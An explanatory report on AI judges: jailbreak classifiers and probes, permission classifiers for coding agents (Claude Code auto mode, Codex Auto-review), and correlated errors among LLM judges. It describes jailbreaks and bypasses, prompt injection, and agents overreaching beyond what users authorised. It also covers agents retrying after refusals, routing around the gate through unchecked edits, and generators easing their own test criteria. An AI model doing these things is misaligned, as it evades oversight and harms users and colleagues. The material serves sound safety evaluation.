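The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with the classifier corrects more mistakes than combining two classifiers. Averaging two evaluations helped AlphaGo in a similar way. But the probe depends on one chatbot's activations, so developers who replace the chatbot have to train a new probe and lose some of the freedom to change the proposer and the judge separately.

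| Design | Serious failures | Test queries | Production traffic refused | Computation, relative to old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the chatbot. It also describes the 0.05% flag rate, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% in the 2025 paper as the baseline. Compared with the old design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused less often than the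 final system.

The evidence on security is weaker. The three designs that judge question and answer jointly had a combined 8 serious failures in about 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time, but the rules and rewards for testers also changed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries come at random, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, at 95% confidence.

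Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They also report that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and that bugs in the surrounding software again created effective jailbreaks, which even a perfect classifier could not have prevented.

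### Probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge can also fail when it has plenty of context but combines it badly. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short malicious request hidden in a large codebase barely changes the result. When trained only on short prompts, this probe missed 99% of attacks in very long ones.

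Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt fixes the dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe combined with a language model made fewer errors than either alone, even when the language model judged only 8% of prompts, although the error bars were wide. When another model disguised attacks by rewriting them as parts of a story, the preferred probe missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%. The team says its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

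### Pressure that comes from users

In these systems, the optimization pressure comes from users, who try one prompt after another and learn from each blocked attempt. The chatbot need not be trying to deceive its judge, and may even have been trained to refuse the same requests, but it can still help users by following an instruction to disguise its answer. As with the adversary that beat KataGo, the judge's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy on inputs chosen to defeat it.

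The number of serious failures per thousand queries also understates the danger, because it counts how often people discover a working strategy, and each strategy can be reused and shared. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks that relies only on whether the system blocked each input. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

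Defenders have some advantages too. Disguising a conversation can make the chatbot less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. Developers can also investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the gate, and retrain the classifier when they discover a new attack. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and says that, for certain types of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The institute still found vulnerabilities.

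### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A public bug bounty of about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, according to SC Media. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

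Amazon researchers also found a way past the safeguards. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30.

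Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold then usually reaches only harmless material. When the classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead. This fallback inconveniences a user whose harmless request is blocked less than a refusal would, so Anthropic can set a wider margin. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Up to one session in 20 was therefore affected, which suggests much stricter classification than in December 2025, when 0.05% of queries were flagged.

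A wide margin can be temporary. At launch, Fable 5's gate blocked almost all biology questions. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier. Anthropic did not have to change the chatbot, which is a practical benefit of a separate judge.

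That month, the research organization FAR.AI tested leading models against a set of common attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail, but *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that passing doesn't guarantee security. FAR.AI used the same toolkit to find universal jailbreaks for other systems, at costs of about $58 and $278.

### Context the judge cannot see

A classifier that judges a whole conversation can still miss a harmful project that a user spreads across several conversations or accounts, because each answer may be acceptable by itself. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns of misuse afterward. This can reveal such a project, but by then the user already has the answers.

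In cybersecurity, even a complete record of the conversations may not show whether a request is legitimate. A professional hired to test a company's defenses and a criminal planning to break in can send exactly the same request. As Anthropic explains in its account of Fable 5's safeguards, the difference is who is doing the work and who authorized it. Anthropic blocks high-risk requests of this kind for all Fable 5 users until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

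## Automatic approval of a coding agent's actions

Authorization matters just as much when a coding agent runs commands on a user's computer. Deleting old files is routine if the user asked for it but damaging if the files belong to a colleague. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files, so the user was the judge. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which hands most of these decisions to a classifier. Auto mode became the default on several plans that August and is now the usual starting mode on every plan.

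### Approval fatigue

People who click "approve" dozens of times a day stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

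But many users also avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some shell commands automatically. OpenAI had the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything.

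### Which actions reach the classifier

Claude Code sorts each action before it runs. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions go ahead. Most edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can review the changes later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Letting some actions skip the classifier saves time and computation, but the classifier can't stop those actions.

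A user's narrow rules, such as one that allows the project's tests to run, still apply. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the classifier.

The classifier launched with more than twenty written rules about what to block, covering actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and searching for usable passwords. Other rules require it to interpret the user's permission strictly, so that whatever the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name. Auto mode should block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

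### A fast stage and a slow stage

Like some of the classifiers on chatbots, this one works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model judges the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and can let the action through. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
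|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. On average, the first stage alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones, so the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. Only about 8 of the roughly 48 blocked actions are dangerous. That proportion of false alarms would be intolerable if every block ended the session, but the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue.

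The 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterward, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

### Hiding the agent's arguments

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed.

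Anthropic removes the results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent still has to read those results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

The company also tried adding the agent's messages and the command results to the classifier's input, which made it worse at catching overreach. When the classifier saw only the commands, it missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

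Hiding so much leaves the classifier without enough context. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the environment. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code now runs its own check for such changes and passes the result to the classifier.

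Some of this context came from a two-week trial in which Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

### Mistaking a vague request for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't clearly permit a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of later, similar ones.

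Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't help either, because the classifier had already identified the danger but misinterpreted what the user meant.

### How people did as judges

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

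The testers would have been little help as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Several features of the study favored the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and less idea of which commands were normal. The commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier is known to be weaker on actions whose danger depends on what the user permitted. The published comparison also gives no false alarm rates. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the result while announcing the new default. Still, the gap is probably too large for these features to explain entirely, and the decline during sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

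Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode but are less conclusive. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users generally chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

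Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate doesn't prove better judgment, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but it is a reason to ask them about fewer and larger decisions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

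### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

The first independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches (parallel versions of a project's code). Many requests were deliberately vague, and permitted and forbidden targets looked alike. In one task, the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

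The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the test permitted. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. The share of sessions in which the agent completed the task safely rose only from 29.7% without the gate to 32.8% with it.

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because the classifier doesn't check every action. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and files inside the project folder, and when the usual command was missing, the agent often edited those lists. Such edits don't go to the classifier, and they accounted for 51 of the 115 misses. However, the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions it did receive (70%), so the unchecked edits explain only about 11 of the 64 percentage points separating this result from Anthropic's.

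The rest comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues built every task around the boundary of what the user had authorized. They stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's and shouldn't be taken as the miss rate in normal use. The classifier also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it received, so a stricter setting wouldn't have solved the problem.

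### When nobody states the limits

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, another team (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The judges allowed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions they received, respectively. Stronger judge models from the same companies didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review at all, and the system treats a refusal as a block.

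The main problem was missing information. Of 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose, and the test's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the judges reconsider the same actions.

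| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a stricter threshold can't achieve. Stating the limits in a sentence helped the agents even more. When all three repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But these sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, whereas real users will leave things out.

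Under Anthropic's own rules, a vague request doesn't authorize whatever target the agent picks, so the classifier should have blocked many of the actions it originally missed, even without the extra sentence. The agent could then have asked the user what they meant.

The experiment also shows that hiding command results can make a judge miss more forbidden actions. With the limits stated, the judge missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when it couldn't see the results and 4% when it could, because a job's number doesn't reveal its owner. Anthropic's own test had favored leaving the results out, but that test added the results and the agent's messages together. Yang and colleagues didn't test results containing planted instructions, which are Anthropic's main reason for hiding them.

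Even a clear limit doesn't help if the judge can't tell what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another the project's script makes the same command delete the source code. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the judge a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves and undoes them otherwise.

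On tasks where a harmless-looking tool hid the damage, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Its method requires that commands can be undone, and a message can't be recalled once it has left the computer, so Caper cuts off network access while a command runs.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

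OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that lets it read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. Actions within the sandbox need no approval. When Codex requests approval to act outside it, a separate agent decides in place of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

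One reason they give for separating the roles is that the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, so the agent may treat a request for permission as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve each action.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the judge | Reading, and most edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
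| Agent's explanations | Hidden | Visible, except private reasoning |
| Command results | Hidden | Visible |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The entries for Codex come from OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*. Letting the reviewer see more can help it work out whose job or file a command affects, but also exposes it to persuasion and planted instructions. OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections of the most serious kinds. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies used different actions and Codex's reviewer sees only actions the sandbox doesn't already allow.

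In Yang and colleagues' test, the Codex reviewer approved some actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorized. When the limits were stated, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. This partly matches OpenAI's description of the feature, which can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorization from the user, but people affected by an approved action, such as a colleague who lost files, might still object.

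Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the agents rather than their judges. Without a judge, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

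Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Research on AI control addresses that harder problem, including how a weaker, trusted model can monitor a stronger, untrusted one.

### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent that receives a refusal can try again. Both companies instruct it to look for a genuinely safer approach and not to seek the same result by other means, but an overeager agent may not comply. If each attempt at a dangerous action has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three passes is

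1 − 0.83³ = 0.43

or 43%. This is why both systems stop the agent after three denials in a row. The second limit in each system catches an agent whose denials are spread out over a longer period.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on an action, repeating the action would leave its chance of getting through at 17%. But the verdicts vary. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier the same 24 forbidden actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent can therefore get an action through on a second try without changing anything, and one that learns from the reasons for each refusal might do better.

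The limit works best when somebody is available to take over. In an interactive session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For runs with no user present, Anthropic's March account said Claude Code would end the process. Anthropic's current documentation says the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This is more convenient for long jobs but weakens the protection against repeated attempts.

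## Language models judging other language models' open-ended work

Auto mode's classifier decides whether a coding agent may take an action, not whether the program the agent is building is good. The program's quality is partly a matter of taste and has no exact test. In March 2026, Anthropic published a developer's account of having another language model judge that quality.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

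The system turns a request of one to four sentences into a working application. It uses three agents that run the same Claude model with different instructions. The planner expands the request into a product specification but leaves out fine technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built afterward. The generator writes the code one feature at a time, and the evaluator tests each feature.

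The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool that operates a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also checks the database and the server's responses. It then grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its minimum, the generator gets a detailed list of faults to fix.

Before the generator starts on a feature, it and the evaluator agree on how to test whether the feature is finished. For a level editor in a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The generator drafts these criteria, so it could make its own task easier, as a proposer could by writing its own theorem statement. Only the evaluator's review of the draft prevents this.

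### Making the evaluator critical

When Anthropic's agents assessed their own work, they tended to praise it, even when it was obviously mediocre to a person. Using a separate evaluator didn't solve this immediately, because language models are also lenient toward other language models' work. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then decided they were minor and approved the work anyway.

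But the separate evaluator was much easier to correct. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading was reasonable, though it still missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly. Anthropic doesn't explain why the generator was harder to make critical. One likely reason is that the generator, unlike the evaluator, has to finish the work, which would be hard if it were told to doubt everything.

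The developer had first tried the method on web page design, with criteria that favored originality and a coherent style. Over 5 to 15 rounds, the scores generally rose and then leveled off, but the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The generator was also given the criteria, and even its first drafts, written before any feedback, were better than designs made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving the generator the criteria, not from the judge's feedback.

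### What the evaluator cost and gained

For a larger test, the developer asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one that looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system's version worked, with some faults, and cost over 20 times as much. This is one comparison, and the person who built the system assessed it. The planner had also written a much more ambitious specification, so the result doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed.

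A later run gives more direct evidence. The developer switched to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and moved the evaluator's testing to the end of the build. Building a music production program took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. It was less useful for judging the music, because Claude can't hear.

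The newer model could also do more tasks reliably without help, and for those the developer considered the evaluator "unnecessary overhead". That is reasonable when the goal is a better application on average. But a judge meant to prevent rare but serious harm may still be worth using when the proposer is nearly always right.

### Judges that favor similar models

Anthropic's generator and evaluator may have the same blind spots because they run on the same model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers that found language models biased toward their own writing. The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favor other models that make similar mistakes.

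They first needed a measure of similarity that doesn't simply reward accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The basic measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The version Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

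Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 difficult questions in two forms. Their multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the models' free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

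Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for five of the judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the other four, which were among the largest judges. Larger judges therefore seem less biased, but choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee neutrality.

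### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on a larger scale. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

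Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company to mark other models' answers. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

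Multiple-choice questions have agreed answers, so they are only a rough guide to open-ended work. In the study's third test, which was closer to such work, twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same résumé-job matches by hand. For a typical pair of models, one model's differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 with the other's. This probably overstates how alike the models' errors are, because an odd human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

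### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the proposer and the judge each fail on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of items, so 1% of all items are bad and get through. If their errors have a correlation *ρ*, both fail on a share

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the failure rate of each. With *ρ* = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

| Correlation | Bad items let through, as a share of all items | Share of bad items caught | Share of accepted items that are good |
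|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% | 94.9% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 93.1% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |

The proposer alone is right 90% of the time, and at a correlation of 0.6 the judge raises the share of good items by only about three percentage points. The judge's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so testing it by itself would not reveal the problem. The correlated judge might even seem better to users, because it wrongly blocks 4% of good items, compared with 10% for the independent judge.

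Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is different from the correlation of 0.6 in this example, which also depends on how often the models are wrong on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers to 1,000 such items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

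Some of these shared "errors" may be cases where the models were right and most people were wrong. But the average correlation was 0.44 in another test, where judges chose the better of two answers and the answer key didn't come from a vote. These models are old, and the trend Goel and colleagues found suggests that newer ones won't necessarily be more independent.

### Adding more judges

Developers sometimes use a panel of models and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges will correct one another. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

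*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is now their average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine was right on 72.0% of the items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94%. On two other sets of similar questions, the panel did worse than its best member. A developer wouldn't know in advance which member was best, but would gain little from paying for all nine.

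All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on about 9% of them, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the most effective of the stable methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### What makes a judge more independent

Using a model from another company helps only slightly. In Kohli's main test, two models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. In the example above, that would reduce the bad items let through from 4.9% to 4.5%. The least correlated pair would let through 2.4%, so measuring the correlation for each pair is more useful than choosing by company. Developers would have to measure it on their own task, since it may differ between tasks.

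Giving the judge different information can improve its judgments more. When Yang and colleagues told permission judges the limits that users had left out, both misses and false alarms fell sharply. Asking the judge to think longer about the same information is less reliable. When Kohli had the models reason step by step, their average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell.

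Tools can provide information that neither model had. Anthropic's evaluator may make the same mistake as the generator about whether some code works, but if it clicks a button and nothing happens, it has evidence of the mistake. The reports of broken features support this, though Anthropic didn't compare the evaluator with one that only read the code. Tools help less with taste, since a browser can show whether a menu opens but not whether the page is original.

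People probably judge more independently of one another than models do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favors people, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

People are also slower and, as the approval prompts showed, stop paying attention when they have too much to check. It is more practical to have them audit a sample of a model's verdicts, which Kim and colleagues recommend doing for every combination of judge and judged model. But Dorner and colleagues, cited by Kohli, found that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, correcting its bias statistically can at most halve the number of human-checked answers needed.

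### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are particularly hard to judge because nobody knows yet which ones will succeed, and even experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. A model that did this well might take over some of the feedback that researchers now give one another.

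Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, most of them based on real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

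The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. None of the others did significantly better or worse than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved similarly when it scored one proposal at a time. This suggests some skill, but both results come from the same small set of pairs.

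Three newer models did no better in a November 2026 rerun. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. With so few pairs, a score below chance could be bad luck. It could also mean that a model consistently chooses proposals that the researchers don't, which more reasoning alone might not fix.

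Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the models' errors. Some models changed their estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

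The way the proposals were selected may also have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had generated many more proposals than the researchers saw, graded them, and discarded the weaker ones. If other models judge proposals in much the same way, this filtering removed many of the differences they could have recognized and left mostly those that only people notice.

### When experts disagree

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and they agreed 49% of the time afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments made with strong confidence. The 77% on the final benchmark therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and people would agree much less often on a typical pair of proposals.

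This limits how well any judge can score. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. A perfect judge would agree with an expert only when the expert is right, so its score would be *q*.

| Judgments compared | Agreement between experts | Score of a perfect judge |
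|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

These figures are rough because experts differ in skill and often share assumptions. If they share a mistaken assumption, a judge that makes the same mistake can score higher than one that is always right. A benchmark like this can identify a poor judge but can't reliably identify one that is better than the experts.

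More careful reading would settle some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Another 23% were about facts that experiments might settle, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and more evidence might never resolve those disagreements because there may be no single right answer.

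Other benchmarks use later events instead of expert votes. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had six models write proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. Both methods produce clear results, but popular research isn't always good research. *IdeaTaste* also gives a model no credit for an idea better than what researchers published.

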